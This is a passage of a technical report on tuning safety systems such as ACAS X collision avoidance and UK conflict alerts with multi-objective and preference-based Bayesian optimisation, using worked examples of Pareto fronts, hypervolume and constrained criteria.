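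Lepird warns that the designs would probably have improved even without new weights, because the second search started where the first had ended. He lacked the resources to run the comparison needed to settle this. The agreement with the comments is also weak confirmation, because the same people gave both the comments and the preferences after seeing the same designs.

Comparing five designs also gives limited information about twelve weights. The difference between any two of the designs is a combination of the four differences between the first design and the others. People's choices can therefore inform at most four independent combinations of the weights, however many people answer. The rest of the information in the new weights came from the prior, which was Lepird's intuition. Repeating the procedure with new designs reduces this problem.

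### Learning preferences during the search

Lepird's procedure continues the search with a single estimate of the weights, as if it were correct. Astudillo and Frazier (2019), in *Multi-attribute Bayesian optimization with interactive preference learning*, keep the remaining uncertainty and let it influence which design to simulate next. They fit a surrogate to each metric and a probability distribution to the parameters θ of the utility function. They then choose the design x with the highest expected improvement under utility uncertainty,

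EI-UU(x) = E[max(U(f(x); θ) − U*(θ), 0)]

where f(x) is the predicted set of metrics, U is the utility, and U*(θ) is the utility of the best design simulated so far if θ is correct. The average covers the uncertainty in both the metrics and the preferences.

An invented example shows why this can change the search. Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely and the best design so far has a utility of 0.70 under both. Candidate P has a utility of 0.90 under the first set and 0.30 under the second, and candidate Q has 0.74 under both. An optimiser using the average weights would give P a utility of 0.60 and so would simulate Q. But the decision-maker picks the final design from all those simulated and can reject P if the second set is correct. The expected improvement is therefore half of 0.20, or 0.10, for P and 0.04 for Q.

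In Astudillo and Frazier's procedure, the decision-maker compares two randomly chosen earlier designs before each new simulation. At the end, the decision-maker receives a menu of the simulated designs that no other simulated design dominates. The procedure substantially outperformed random search and ParEGO, a common method for optimising several objectives, in all five test problems.

Learning preferences improved the results in four of the five tests. The exception was the placement of three ambulance bases, judged by how many response times fell into each of five intervals. A small group of placements was good for a wide range of preferences, so asking about preferences could improve the result very little. All the tests used a simulated decision-maker that answered without error and had a utility function of exactly the assumed form, so they do not show how well the procedure works with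 real people.

*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) separates the questions from the simulations. A person compares many pairs of outcomes in one sitting, the computer runs a batch of simulations, and the two stages alternate. The outcomes need not come from simulated designs, since the surrogate can predict plausible ones. When each evaluation takes 20 minutes, as for ACAS X, this spares experts a long wait between questions. To avoid asking about impossible outcomes, such as no NMACs and no alerts, the procedure draws one plausible version of the simulator from the surrogate and chooses a pair of outcomes attainable under that version.

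They also drop the fixed formula for utility and model it as a Gaussian process g, the same kind of model that the surrogate uses for metrics. The probability that someone prefers outcome y₁ to y₂ is

Φ((g(y₁) − g(y₂)) / (√2 λ))

where λ measures how erratic the answers are and the analyst estimates it from the data. Unlike in Lepird's model, mistakes become rarer as the gap in utility grows. If the gap equals λ, the person picks the better outcome 76 per cent of the time, and if it is three times λ, 98 per cent. In simulation studies that included the design of a vehicle, Lin and colleagues found better designs than methods that search the whole Pareto front or learn preferences directly from the design parameters.

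*One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, by Ungredda, Branke and colleagues (2021), presents a method that elicits preferences only once, for problems where the budget allows very few evaluations. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Decision Support in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) presents a method that found high-utility designs with few questions on test problems with up to nine objectives, whereas ACAS X has twelve metrics.

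### Inconsistent answers and the wrong formula

Experts sometimes prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, or answer the same question differently on another day. A probabilistic model can allow for such inconsistencies. If the expert in the two-metric example chose the new table once and the old one the next time, the set of equal weights would have a probability of 0.77, and the expected weight for NMACs would return to 0.51. But the model in Astudillo and Frazier's tests treats every answer as certain, so a single mistake would permanently exclude the true weights. Their framework can also account for mistaken answers, and anyone using it with real experts would need that option.

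A model that treats experts' mistakes as random does not correct for systematic ones. If most experts favour whichever design comes first on the page, more answers will only narrow the estimate around the wrong weights. Varying the order of the designs and repeating some questions can reduce this risk.

A wrongly assumed formula is harder to correct because the method treats sensible answers as mistakes. In the example with designs at (0.1, 0.9), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.55, 0.55), an expert may well prefer the compromise to both extremes. As calculated earlier, no weighted sum agrees with both choices. The Bayesian method would settle near equal weights, for which both extremes beat the compromise. The optimiser would then select a design that the expert had rejected, and repeating the same questions would not change that.

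Transforming the metrics can solve the problem. With Lepird's exponential formula, targets of 1 and equal weights, the compromise scores 1.35 and each extreme scores 1.63, where lower is better. His method can also handle formulas that are not linear in the weights, but it must then estimate the probability of each answer by random sampling. This took about 20 seconds with three weights and 20 answers.

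The Gaussian process of Lin and colleagues does not require a chosen formula and can even represent a preference for a middle value, such as a material that is neither too stiff nor too flexible. But unless the designer builds in the assumption that fewer NMACs are better, the model has to learn it from the experts' answers. For a safety metric, a restrictive formula that fixes the direction of preference may be the better choice, as long as the experts' answers do not repeatedly contradict it.

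### Rare catastrophes

People have little basis for comparing very small probabilities. Metrics 1 and 2 in the ACAS X optimisation averaged about 26 and 2 per million, which suggests that they measure near-collisions. An expert who sees 26 per million for one design and 23 for another can tell which is safer, but can't easily judge how many extra alerts the difference justifies. In Lepird's small test, one expert's choices cut the weight for near mid-air collisions (NMACs) from 0.990 to 0.508. The original weight may have been far too high, or the expert may have overlooked differences that looked tiny. The test results fit both explanations, because they were compared only with what the same expert wanted.

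Designers can present the numbers in a form that is easier to judge. If aircraft have ten million such encounters over a decade, the difference of 3 per million amounts to 30 NMACs. If, as estimated, fewer than one in ten NMACs is a collision, fewer than three of these would be collisions. Experts can weigh three possible collisions against a given number of alerts more meaningfully than they can compare two small decimals, though they may still disagree about the answer.

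The designer can also fix the value of safety separately and ask experts only about the other metrics. Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer took a similar approach when they modelled how air taxis land, for which no flight data existed. They fixed a large reward for landing and a penalty for flying backwards. An expert then compared sets of simulated landings and picked the more realistic set. From these choices, the team inferred the penalties for jerky movement, acceleration and speed near the ground. This took only a few minutes of the expert's time and avoided questions about what the team already knew. For collision avoidance, the designer would have to justify the fixed value by other means, such as an official safety requirement.

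An expert may also have a limit in mind instead of a weight. In one test, Astudillo and Frazier tuned an investment strategy for a client who wanted the highest return within an unknown limit on risk. Learning about the limit from comparisons improved their results. A model that assumes fixed weights would misrepresent this client's preferences, which depend only on return until risk reaches the limit.

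### Experts who disagree

Lepird consulted groups with different stakes in ACAS X. Pilots have to fly the manoeuvres, regulators answer for accidents, and manufacturers have to sell the equipment. He combined their preferences into one set of weights, as if they came from a single person. His model therefore treats a lasting disagreement between two groups the same way as one person's inconsistent answers. If regulators chose the new table in the two-metric example and pilots chose the old one, the expected weight for NMACs would be 0.51, just as for the inconsistent expert. That weight may not match either group's view. A group that answers more questions also has more influence on the result.

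Pooling can produce contradictions even when each expert is consistent. Suppose one expert ranks three designs X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three experts prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The model would treat this cycle as noise, although no expert made a mistake.

One argument for pooling is that ACAS X needs one logic for everyone, so someone has to combine the views, and a calculation at least applies the same rule to every answer. The combined weights also led to designs that satisfied the sponsors. But the sponsors are only one of the interested groups, and Lepird does not report how much the groups disagreed or whether each preferred the new designs to the old.

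Fitting separate weights for each group would show whether the disagreement affects which design each group prefers. As with the ambulance bases, the same designs may be good for a wide range of preferences, so the groups could disagree about the weights and still choose the same logic. If they favour different designs, the team can simulate the best candidates for each group and list them all with their metrics, in a menu like Astudillo and Frazier's. The groups then negotiate over specific designs, and whoever makes the final decision has to give reasons for overruling any group. A team that still wants a single objective has to decide how much each group's weights should count, which cannot be determined from comparisons between designs.

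## Finding the set of best trade-offs before choosing one

The optimiser can also search for all the best trade-offs between the metrics instead of combining them into a single objective. People then choose among the resulting designs, so nobody has to state weights or answer preference questions first. Lepird explains that this order can be safer because, if the weights are wrong, the design people would have wanted gets a poor score and the optimiser will probably never find it.

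A team could map the trade-offs by repeatedly changing the weights a little and rerunning the search. Lepird sees two problems with this, besides the compromises that weighted sums miss. Nobody knows in advance how much to change the weights, and changes that are too small lead to nearly identical designs, while changes that are too large leave gaps in the map. Each search also repeats the early work of moving away from settings that are bad on every metric.

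### Dominance and the Pareto front

The Pareto front contains every design that no other possible design dominates. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. An optimiser simulates only some of the possible designs, so it returns those that no other simulated design dominates, which approximate the Pareto front.

The table below lists the old and new logic tables from the running example, along with six invented ones. It leaves out reversals. The last two columns relate to the algorithm described in the next part.

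| Logic table | NMACs in 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Rank | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3,000 | 1 | infinite |
| B (the new table) | 15 | 2,300 | 1 | 0.84 |
| C | 17 | 1,900 | 1 | 0.69 |
| D (the old table) | 20 | 1,500 | 1 | 1.16 |
| E | 28 | 900 | 1 | infinite |
| F | 18 | 2,400 | 2 | |
| G | 22 | 1,600 | 2 | |
| H | 25 | 2,500 | 3 | |

B has fewer NMACs and fewer alerts than F, so anyone who cares only about these two metrics can discard F without deciding how many alerts an NMAC is worth. B and D are each better on one metric, so dominance is not enough to choose between them.

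### How NSGA-II works

*A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that uses dominance to decide which designs survive. Each generation starts with N parents and N offspring. The algorithm gives rank 1 to every design that no other dominates, sets those aside, gives rank 2 to those that no remaining design dominates, and continues until it has ranked enough designs to fill the N places in the next generation. It then fills those places rank by rank, starting with rank 1.

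Usually the last rank to be admitted has more designs than there are places left. NSGA-II then prefers designs in sparsely populated parts of the front, which it identifies by their crowding distance. It sorts the designs of that rank by each metric in turn and adds up the gaps between each design's two neighbours:

crowding distance = Σ (next value − previous value) / (largest value − smallest value)

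The sum runs over the metrics. Designs at either end of the range have an infinite distance, so they survive first.

Suppose the eight tables above are four parents and four offspring. Five of them have rank 1, but only four can survive. C's neighbours are B and D, so its crowding distance is (20 − 15)/16 + (2,300 − 1,500)/2,100 = 0.69. This is the lowest of the five, so the algorithm drops C.

To produce offspring, NSGA-II repeatedly draws two survivors at random and selects the one with the better rank or, if their ranks are equal, the larger crowding distance. It then combines the selected designs' parameters and randomly changes some of the values. Parents compete with their offspring for places, so the algorithm does not lose a good design just because its offspring are worse. But it can still drop a design like C, which no other table dominates, so a careful team keeps a separate record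 of every non-dominated design it has simulated.

Sorting the designs takes little time, but the search needs thousands of simulations, which for the full ACAS X logic would take months.

### Hypervolume and expected improvement of the front

When simulations are slow, the optimiser can use a surrogate model to choose which designs to simulate, but it needs a measure of how much a new design would improve the whole front. The usual measure is hypervolume, which for two metrics is the area of the region that the designs on the front dominate, bounded by a reference point worse than any result of interest.

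With a reference point of 30 NMACs and 3,000 alerts, table D dominates an area of (30 − 20) × (3,000 − 1,500) = 15,000. Including B adds (20 − 15) × (3,000 − 2,300) = 3,500, for a total of 18,500. Another table with 17 NMACs and 1,800 alerts would add (20 − 17) × (2,300 − 1,800) = 1,500. F would add nothing because B dominates it.

The surrogates predict a range of possible results for an untested setting x, so the optimiser averages the gain over that range. If P is the current front, HV its hypervolume and f(x) the predicted set of metrics, the expected hypervolume improvement is

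EHVI(x) = E[HV(P ∪ {f(x)}) − HV(P)]

Suppose the front consists of B and D. One candidate has an equal chance of producing 17 NMACs and 1,800 alerts or 21 NMACs and 2,400 alerts. The first result would add 1,500 and the second would add nothing, because B dominates it, so the expected gain is 750. Another candidate is certain to produce 19 NMACs and 2,000 alerts, which would add 300. The optimiser therefore simulates the first candidate.

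*Bgolearn* (2026), which presents software for discovering materials, calls this criterion the gold standard for such searches. The software calculates it exactly for two metrics and estimates it from random samples for three or more. ParEGO does not use hypervolume. As Ungredda and colleagues describe it, ParEGO draws new random weights before each simulation, combines the metrics with a Chebyshev formula and applies ordinary expected improvement to the result. *Simple Extensions of Single-Objective Acquisition Functions and Hedge Strategies* (2026) uses ordinary single-objective criteria to generate candidates and hypervolume to rank them.

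Hypervolume needs no weights to put the metrics on a common scale. Counting alerts in hundreds instead of units divides every area by 100 and leaves the candidates' ranking unchanged. However, the choice of reference point affects the search much as weights would. With the reference point at 30 NMACs, table E would add 1,200 to the front of B and D, less than the 1,500 from the table with 17 NMACs. With the reference point at 40 NMACs, E would add 7,200 and the table with 17 NMACs still 1,500, so the search would favour designs that rarely alert. Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021), in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, assume that the decision-maker specifies this point, so the decision-maker still has to express some preferences before the search.

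### Tuning the conflict alerts for London's airspace

*Multi-Objective Optimisation of Safety Related Systems*, by Everson and Fieldsend, applies this approach to the Short Term Conflict Alert system (STCA), which warns UK air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close within about two minutes. STCA checks pairs of aircraft every four seconds. It projects their paths in straight lines, tests whether they are already too close, checks for dangerous turns and combines the results. The airspace above London has 16 types of region with 96 parameters each, plus a few general parameters, for a total of about 1,550.

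The national air traffic service, NATS, had tuned the alert system's settings by hand for ten years. Beasley and colleagues had tried to automate the tuning in 2002 by optimising a weighted sum of genuine alerts, nuisance alerts and warning time, but their search got stuck at local optima and someone had to restart it by hand. A designer also can't tell what kind of system a set of weights will produce without knowing the shape of the trade-off curve. Fieldsend and Everson illustrate this in *ROC Optimisation of Safety Related Systems* with three hypothetical curves. Equal weights select a setting whose true-positive rate is three times its false-positive rate on the first curve, twice on the second and 1.1 times on the third.

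The two objectives in the later study were STCA's true-positive rate, the share of serious encounters in which it alerts, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless encounters in which it alerts. The data were about 170,000 pairs of radar tracks from past serious encounters and two weeks of ordinary traffic in 2001. On NATS's advice, the team left out encounters in which a planned level-off had prevented a conflict. Their earlier paper had counted alerts in these encounters as false, so even with two simple metrics they had to decide what counted as a mistake.

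They tuned the 912 parameters that NATS had set differently in different regions, keeping each within the range NATS already used. Their algorithm is simpler than NSGA-II. It keeps an archive of non-dominated settings, starting from the hand-tuned setting and random ones. At each step it copies one setting from the archive, changes each parameter with probability 0.2 and evaluates the copy. If no archived setting dominates the copy, the algorithm adds it to the archive and removes any settings it dominates.

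After 6,000 evaluations, which took about 12 days, the archive contained 76 settings. Everson and Fieldsend give exact rates for three of them.

| Position on the front | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 38.55% | 0.08% |
| Middle | 64.87% | 0.52% |
| Upper end | 67.86% | 3.68% |

Several of the 76 settings dominated the hand-tuned one, but only by a small margin. NATS's engineers had come close to the corner of the curve, where it turns from steep to flat. Because STCA processes so many pairs of aircraft, even a small improvement could remove many nuisance alerts without losing genuine ones. The search started from the hand-tuned setting, so it is unclear whether the algorithm would have got that far without it.

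Everson and Fieldsend consider the curve more important than the improvement, because it shows how many nuisance alerts come with each further genuine one. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pairs are dangerous. Moving from the lower end of the curve to the middle adds about 26 genuine and 440 nuisance alerts, or about 17 nuisance alerts for each genuine one. Moving from the middle to the upper end adds 3 genuine and about 3,160 nuisance alerts, or more than 1,000 for each genuine one. Controllers can discuss whether the second move is worthwhile without first agreeing on a formula.

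The team then added warning time as a third objective and ran 5,000 more steps. The new front had almost four times as many settings. Much longer warnings were possible only with many more nuisance alerts, and warning time hardly changed near the corner. NATS could therefore choose a setting there using only the first two metrics.

To estimate how much the results depended on the particular encounters, they drew 500 random samples from the data with replacement and recalculated the rates for each. With N dangerous encounters and a true-positive rate of T, the rate has a standard deviation of √(T(1 − T)/N). If N were 500, a rate of 65 per cent would have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The rates varied considerably between samples, so a small advantage over the hand-tuned setting needs checking on new traffic.

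### Traffic alerts in ACAS X

Lepird used NSGA-II on the traffic alert logic of ACAS X, which he could evaluate much faster than the whole system. A traffic alert warns the crew about a nearby aircraft without telling them to manoeuvre, and normally comes before an advisory. His main metrics were the number of traffic alerts and the number of surprise advisories, meaning those without a traffic alert at least six seconds earlier. He also counted alerts that stopped and started again, and measured how long alerts lasted.

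A separate decision process for traffic alerts would have enlarged the lookup tables, possibly beyond what aircraft hardware can store. Puntin and Kochenderfer had therefore proposed using the costs that ACAS X already looks up for its advisories. Their rule turned on a traffic alert when the expected cost of issuing no advisory was above one threshold and the expected cost of the lowest-cost advisory exceeded the cost of issuing none by at most a small amount, set by a second threshold. The second condition was meant to prevent traffic alerts when an advisory was unlikely to follow. A third threshold determined when to turn the alert off.

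Testing a grid of values to find good thresholds had taken more than a week on a computing cluster. Lepird made his simulated pilots ignore traffic alerts and respond only to advisories. The aircraft then flew the same paths whatever the thresholds were, so he could simulate each encounter once, save the costs at every second and reapply the alert rule to the saved file. The time to evaluate 100,000 encounters fell from about three minutes on 64 computing nodes to 1.67 seconds on one machine. Safety experts at the FAA confirmed that the chosen metrics depend little on how pilots respond to traffic alerts. But real pilots often manoeuvre after an alert, and the warning can speed up their response to an advisory, so this method can't measure the effect of traffic alerts on collisions.

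He also simplified the NSGA-II search to two parameters and two metrics. The two thresholds for turning alerts on determine the number of alerts and surprise advisories, so he could tune the third threshold afterwards. The search ran for 50 generations with a population of 100, which he says took 40 minutes. At 1.67 seconds each, 5,000 evaluations would take over two hours, but either time is short enough to be practical.

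The resulting front was worse than TCAS. ACAS X would have had about three times as many surprise advisories as TCAS if it matched TCAS on traffic alerts, and about twice as many traffic alerts if it matched TCAS on surprise advisories. A week-long exhaustive search gave similar results, so NSGA-II was not the cause. Puntin and Kochenderfer had reported good results with the same rule, but the advisory logic had since changed, which changed the costs that the rule relied on.

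To find the fault, Lepird plotted the system's behaviour when two level aircraft flew directly at each other at 250 knots. The plot showed a large gap with no traffic alert when the aircraft were at the same altitude and about 25 seconds from closest approach. ACAS X deliberately delays its advisory in this situation. Until it issues one, both "climb" and "descend" have high costs, so the second condition failed although the aircraft were in obvious danger. Delaying the traffic alert is pointless here, because an advisory to climb or descend will follow within seconds. The plot also showed unnecessary alerts at altitude differences of around 600 ft, probably caused by the coarse altitude steps in the table.

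He changed the "and" between the two conditions to "or", so that either would trigger an alert. This closed the gap and, to his surprise, also removed the unnecessary alerts. When he ran NSGA-II again, some designs on the new front dominated TCAS. Experts at the FAA chose one of them, and he then set the third threshold by hand.

| Metric | TCAS | ACAS X with the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic alerts | 1,224 | 1,056 |
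| Surprise advisories | 13 | 13 |
| Alerts that stopped and restarted | 31 | 11 |
| Average duration | 24.33 seconds | 22.86 seconds |

Lepird describes this as an improvement on every metric, but surprise advisories were tied at 13. The tie is uncertain, since the difference between two independent counts of that size has a standard error of about 5. The reductions in traffic alerts and restarts are better supported. Some surprises are unavoidable because the cost table covers only the last 40 seconds before closest approach. A crew that receives an advisory 35 seconds before that point cannot have had six seconds' warning.

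A single score would probably have hidden the faulty rule. An optimiser with fixed weights would have returned the best thresholds for the "and" rule, and if the result had been disappointing, the team could have blamed the weights and kept adjusting them. The front showed that the weights were not the problem, because no design on it matched TCAS on both metrics. The exhaustive search ruled out a fault in the optimiser, which left the rule itself. Lepird needed the plot to locate the error, but he also needed TCAS as a benchmark, because without it the first front would have looked like an ordinary trade-off.

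### A Pareto front from observed driving

In *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, Elayan and Kontar (2026) built a Pareto front from recorded traffic instead of simulations. Their data come from two sites in Washington, D.C. At one, automated cars turned left through four city intersections. At the other, 21 cars with driver assistance travelled in a single lane along half a kilometre of motorway.

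They gave every time step three scores between 0 and 1. Safety is based on the estimated risk from surrounding road users. Efficiency is higher when a car follows the one in front closely and dampens changes in speed instead of passing them on to the car behind. Interaction is higher when the car accelerates smoothly and brakes gently. Only 43 time steps, or 0.23 per cent, were Pareto-optimal, which they interpret as evidence that cars rarely do well on all three objectives at once. These time steps averaged 0.92 for safety, 0.94 for efficiency and 0.76 for interaction, against 0.76, 0.80 and 0.50 for the rest. The team then fitted a smooth surface to the 43 points. The median distance to this surface was largest for interaction, at 0.45, so they see the most room for improvement there.

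The small percentage is weak evidence about the cars, because such a percentage is normal for any large set of points. The figures imply about 18,700 time steps. If the three scores were unrelated random numbers, the expected number of non-dominated points among n would be

½ [(Σ 1/i)² + Σ 1/i²]

with both sums running from i = 1 to n. For 18,700 points this is about 55, slightly more than the 43 in the study. With ten times as much random data, the expected number would be 82, and the share would fall from 0.29 to 0.04 per cent although nothing about the driving had changed. The higher average scores are also to be expected, since the selection favours time steps with high scores.

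Recorded trajectories also can't show what else a car could have done. A car on a clear road can score well on safety and smoothness without any skill, while a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian scores badly even if braking was the best available action. Their scores therefore reflect the difficulty of the situation as well as driving quality. In the STCA and ACAS X studies, every setting was tested on the same encounters, so differences in the results came from the settings. Elayan and Kontar acknowledge that their data cover few cars and manoeuvres. They suggest using the surface as a reward for training driving systems, but these systems could learn to seek easy situations unless the reward accounts for the surroundings.

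### What happens with more metrics

The fronts for STCA and ACAS X had two or three metrics. With more metrics, the number of designs needed to cover a front rises steeply. According to *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022), if describing a front for two metrics takes s designs, describing one for k metrics at the same resolution takes s^(k−1). If s is five, five metrics require 625 designs, and the twelve metrics of the full ACAS X optimisation would require about 49 million. Fronts with more than three metrics are also hard to visualise.

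Dominance becomes less useful as metrics are added, because a design needs to be better on just one metric to avoid being dominated. On the test problems in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021), fewer than 5 per cent of solutions were Pareto-optimal with two objectives, about half with seven and over 99 per cent with twenty. When almost every design has rank 1, ranking hardly guides the search.

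NSGA-II can have difficulty with as few as three metrics. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, proved that on a simple problem with three or more objectives it can't find the full front in any practical time, even with large populations. They trace the failure to the crowding distance. With two metrics, sorting non-dominated designs by one metric sorts them by the other in reverse, so a design has the same neighbours on both. With three, a design's neighbours on one metric can be far away on the others, so the crowding distance, which sums the gaps between neighbours on each metric, no longer measures how crowded the design's surroundings are.

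The algorithm's successor, NSGA-III, uses a set of reference points to spread out the designs. Wietheger and Doerr (2022) proved in *A Mathematical Runtime Analysis of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III (NSGA-III)* that it efficiently finds the whole front of the three-objective version if it has enough reference points. But a better algorithm does not reduce the number of designs needed to cover the front. Designers can reduce that number by combining metrics that hardly conflict, or by setting some metrics aside for later, as Lepird did with the restarted alerts.

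### False members of the front

Noise in the simulated metrics wrongly puts some designs on the front. Suppose a team simulates 20 designs that all have a true average of 20 NMACs and 1,500 alerts, using a separate random sample for each, and that chance affects the two metrics independently. On average, between three and four designs will look non-dominated, and the one that looks safest will have only about 12 NMACs in its sample. The team would see a trade-off between safety and alerts that does not exist.

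Such errors can persist because an archive like Everson and Fieldsend's keeps a setting whose results were lucky until another setting dominates it. Meanwhile, it may exclude better settings whose results were less lucky. The person choosing from the front then relies on wrong numbers. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) argues that tests of optimisers should count the loss when a decision-maker picks an inferior design because of these errors.

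Noise also misdirects the surrogate. Daulton and colleagues ran a test problem in which the noise had a standard deviation of 5 per cent of each objective's range. Ordinary expected hypervolume improvement kept testing settings near lucky results, and the final front was clumped together. Their remedy is to draw many plausible versions of the true metrics from the surrogates, work out the front P_t in each version t and average the gain:

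NEHVI(x) ≈ (1/N) Σ HVI(f_t(x) | P_t)

Here HVI is the increase in hypervolume, f_t(x) is the candidate's result in version t, and N is the number of versions. Daulton and colleagues found well-spread fronts with this criterion, although some earlier researchers had concluded that allowing for noise did not help. A team using any criterion can simulate the final candidates again with new encounters before anyone chooses among them.

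### Choosing before or after the search

Someone still has to choose a design from the set. The FAA's experts did this for ACAS X traffic alerts, and Everson and Fieldsend left the decision to the operators of STCA. The choice needs a reason, such as the number of nuisance alerts that controllers will tolerate for each genuine one, even though a visible corner in the curve can make one design look like the obvious choice. The corner's position depends on the scales of the axes, so it could move if the plot showed numbers of alerts instead of percentages.

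People generally find it easier to choose among real options than to state preferences in the abstract, as Ungredda and colleagues point out. They also see what they would give up with each choice. But searching for the whole front uses many simulations on designs that nobody would accept, such as logics that alert almost constantly. If the budget allows only a few designs, the one people would like best probably lies in a gap between them. Choosing afterwards also makes it easier for a group to pick a favourite design and then find reasons for it, whereas weights fixed in advance would bind the group.

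Lepird's two optimisations suggest when to find the front before choosing a trade-off and when to start with preferences. The traffic alerts had two main metrics and took seconds to evaluate, so he could compute the front, and he learned from it that the rule was wrong. The full logic had too many metrics and took too long to simulate for a complete front, so he relied on weights and preference questions. A team that can't compute a complete front can still plot one for the two or three metrics in dispute and use preference questions to narrow it.

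Ungredda and colleagues propose a compromise for slow simulations. Shortly before the simulation budget runs out, they run NSGA-II on the surrogates, which takes little time, and show the decision-maker a dense predicted front. The decision-maker picks a point, and they use the last simulations to look for a solution that matches or beats it. On three test problems with two metrics and simulated decision-makers, this led to significantly better final choices than picking from the finished set. The best time to ask was after about 80 evaluations with a budget of 100, but just before the last one with a budget of 40, because the predicted front was too inaccurate earlier.

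## Limits, multiplied penalties and priority orders in place of weights

People who choose a solution from a Pareto front can still accept more near-collisions in return for fewer alerts. Many designers would rather forbid or limit that trade-off. They can set a limit on near-collisions, multiply the score by a penalty factor that drops to zero after a serious failure, or rank the metrics so that a lower-ranked one counts only when the higher-ranked ones are tied.

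### Minimising alerts under a limit on near-collisions

The epsilon-constraint method minimises one metric and sets limits on the others. For collision avoidance, the problem could be

minimise alerts(x) subject to NMACs(x) ≤ L

With a limit of 18 NMACs in 10,000 encounters, four of the eight logic tables from the earlier example qualify: A, B, C and F. Of these, table C issues the fewest alerts, 1,900, and has 17 NMACs. Table D has 20 NMACs, which exceeds the limit, so it is excluded no matter how few alerts it issues.

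By setting a limit on one metric, a designer can also find compromises that no weighted sum would select. In the example with designs at (0.1, 0.9), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.55, 0.55), a designer who minimises the first metric and limits the second to 0.6 gets the compromise at (0.55, 0.55).

Before a simulation, the optimiser does not know whether a design will meet the limit. If the surrogate predicts n̂ NMACs with a standard deviation of ŝ, the probability is

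P(x meets the limit) = Φ((L − n̂) / ŝ)

Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, multiply expected improvement by this probability:

CEI(x) = EI(x) · P(x meets the limit)

Here EI is the expected reduction in alerts compared with the best design so far that meets the limit. If there are several limits, the optimiser multiplies EI by the probability of meeting each one.

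Suppose the limit is 18 NMACs and table C is the best design so far. The surrogates predict the following for two untested designs, with standard deviations after the ± signs.

| Design | NMACs | Chance of meeting the limit | Alerts | Expected improvement | Constrained expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 16 ± 2 | 0.84 | 1,850 ± 100 | 70 | 59 |
| K | 21 ± 3 | 0.16 | 1,600 ± 100 | 300 | 48 |

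The optimiser simulates J, although K would probably remove six times as many alerts. If the limit were 19, the values would be 65 for J and 76 for K, and the optimiser would simulate K.

The product again assumes that errors in the predicted alerts and NMACs are independent, but they tend to go in opposite directions. The largest improvements therefore tend to occur when a limit is broken, so the formula overstates the value of risky candidates such as K.

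A normal distribution also fits rare events badly, because it allows negative rates. Gelbart and colleagues model the logarithm of a quantity that must be positive, such as running time, and use a binomial distribution for counts of yes-or-no outcomes. The binomial distribution suits NMAC counts.

They compared their criterion with an ordinary search that gave every violation the worst possible score. On a program that sorts documents into topics, their criterion did significantly better over five runs. They attribute the difference to the sharp edges that such fixed scores create.

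### The price hidden in a limit

A designer who sets a limit does not have to name a price for an NMAC, but the limit implies one. Tightening it from 17 to 15 replaces table C with table B, which issues 400 more alerts, or 200 for each NMAC avoided. Loosening it to 20 replaces C with D, which saves 400 alerts, or 133 for each extra NMAC. The rate at which the lowest attainable number of alerts changes with the limit is the limit's shadow price:

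λ = −d alerts*(L) / dL

With only a few separate designs to choose from, the shadow price is a range, here from 133 to 200 alerts per NMAC. A weighted sum with a penalty of 1 for an alert and 150 for an NMAC also selects C. A designer who sets the limit therefore makes the same trade-off as one who sets these weights, but without seeing how many alerts they are accepting to prevent each NMAC.

The two methods differ when circumstances change. If a better sensor prevents some NMACs without extra alerts, a fixed weight lets the optimiser use the gain to reduce either metric, whereas a fixed limit leads it to use the whole gain to remove alerts. Under a fixed limit, the optimiser will also add 5,000 alerts to prevent one more NMAC if the limit requires it. To guard against this, designers can calculate the shadow price after the search and check whether they would defend it openly. If no weighted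 sum would select the chosen design, the shadow price describes only small changes around that design.

Once a design meets the safety limit, making it safer adds no value. Gelbart and colleagues describe a constraint as a utility function with an infinite step, constant wherever the design meets the limit. With a limit of 20 NMACs, the optimiser would therefore choose a design with 20 NMACs and 1,500 alerts over one with 10 NMACs and 1,501 alerts.

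Some algorithms use a weight to enforce the limit. Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, train controllers that must stay in safe states with at least a given probability. They maximise

J = R + ξQ

where R is the expected reward, Q is the predicted probability of staying safe and ξ is an adjustable weight. If the best controller falls short of the required probability, the algorithm raises ξ by a constant factor and searches again. If the controller is safe enough, the algorithm runs it on the real system and lowers ξ for the next round. The designer sets only the required probability, but the protection depends on the accuracy of the model that predicts Q.

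### Multiplied penalties in the NAVSIM driving score

A limit on a rate applies to the total over many encounters, whereas a multiplied penalty applies within each one. *NAVSIM* (2024) presents a widely used benchmark that uses multiplied penalties to score self-driving software on recorded city traffic. The software receives sensor data from one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

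Each scene receives a Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) between 0 and 1:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car is at fault in hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise. EP is the car's progress as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC (time to collision) is 0 if at any point the car would hit something within a set time if it kept its current speed and heading. C is a comfort score based on acceleration and jerk.

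Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, extended the score to

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

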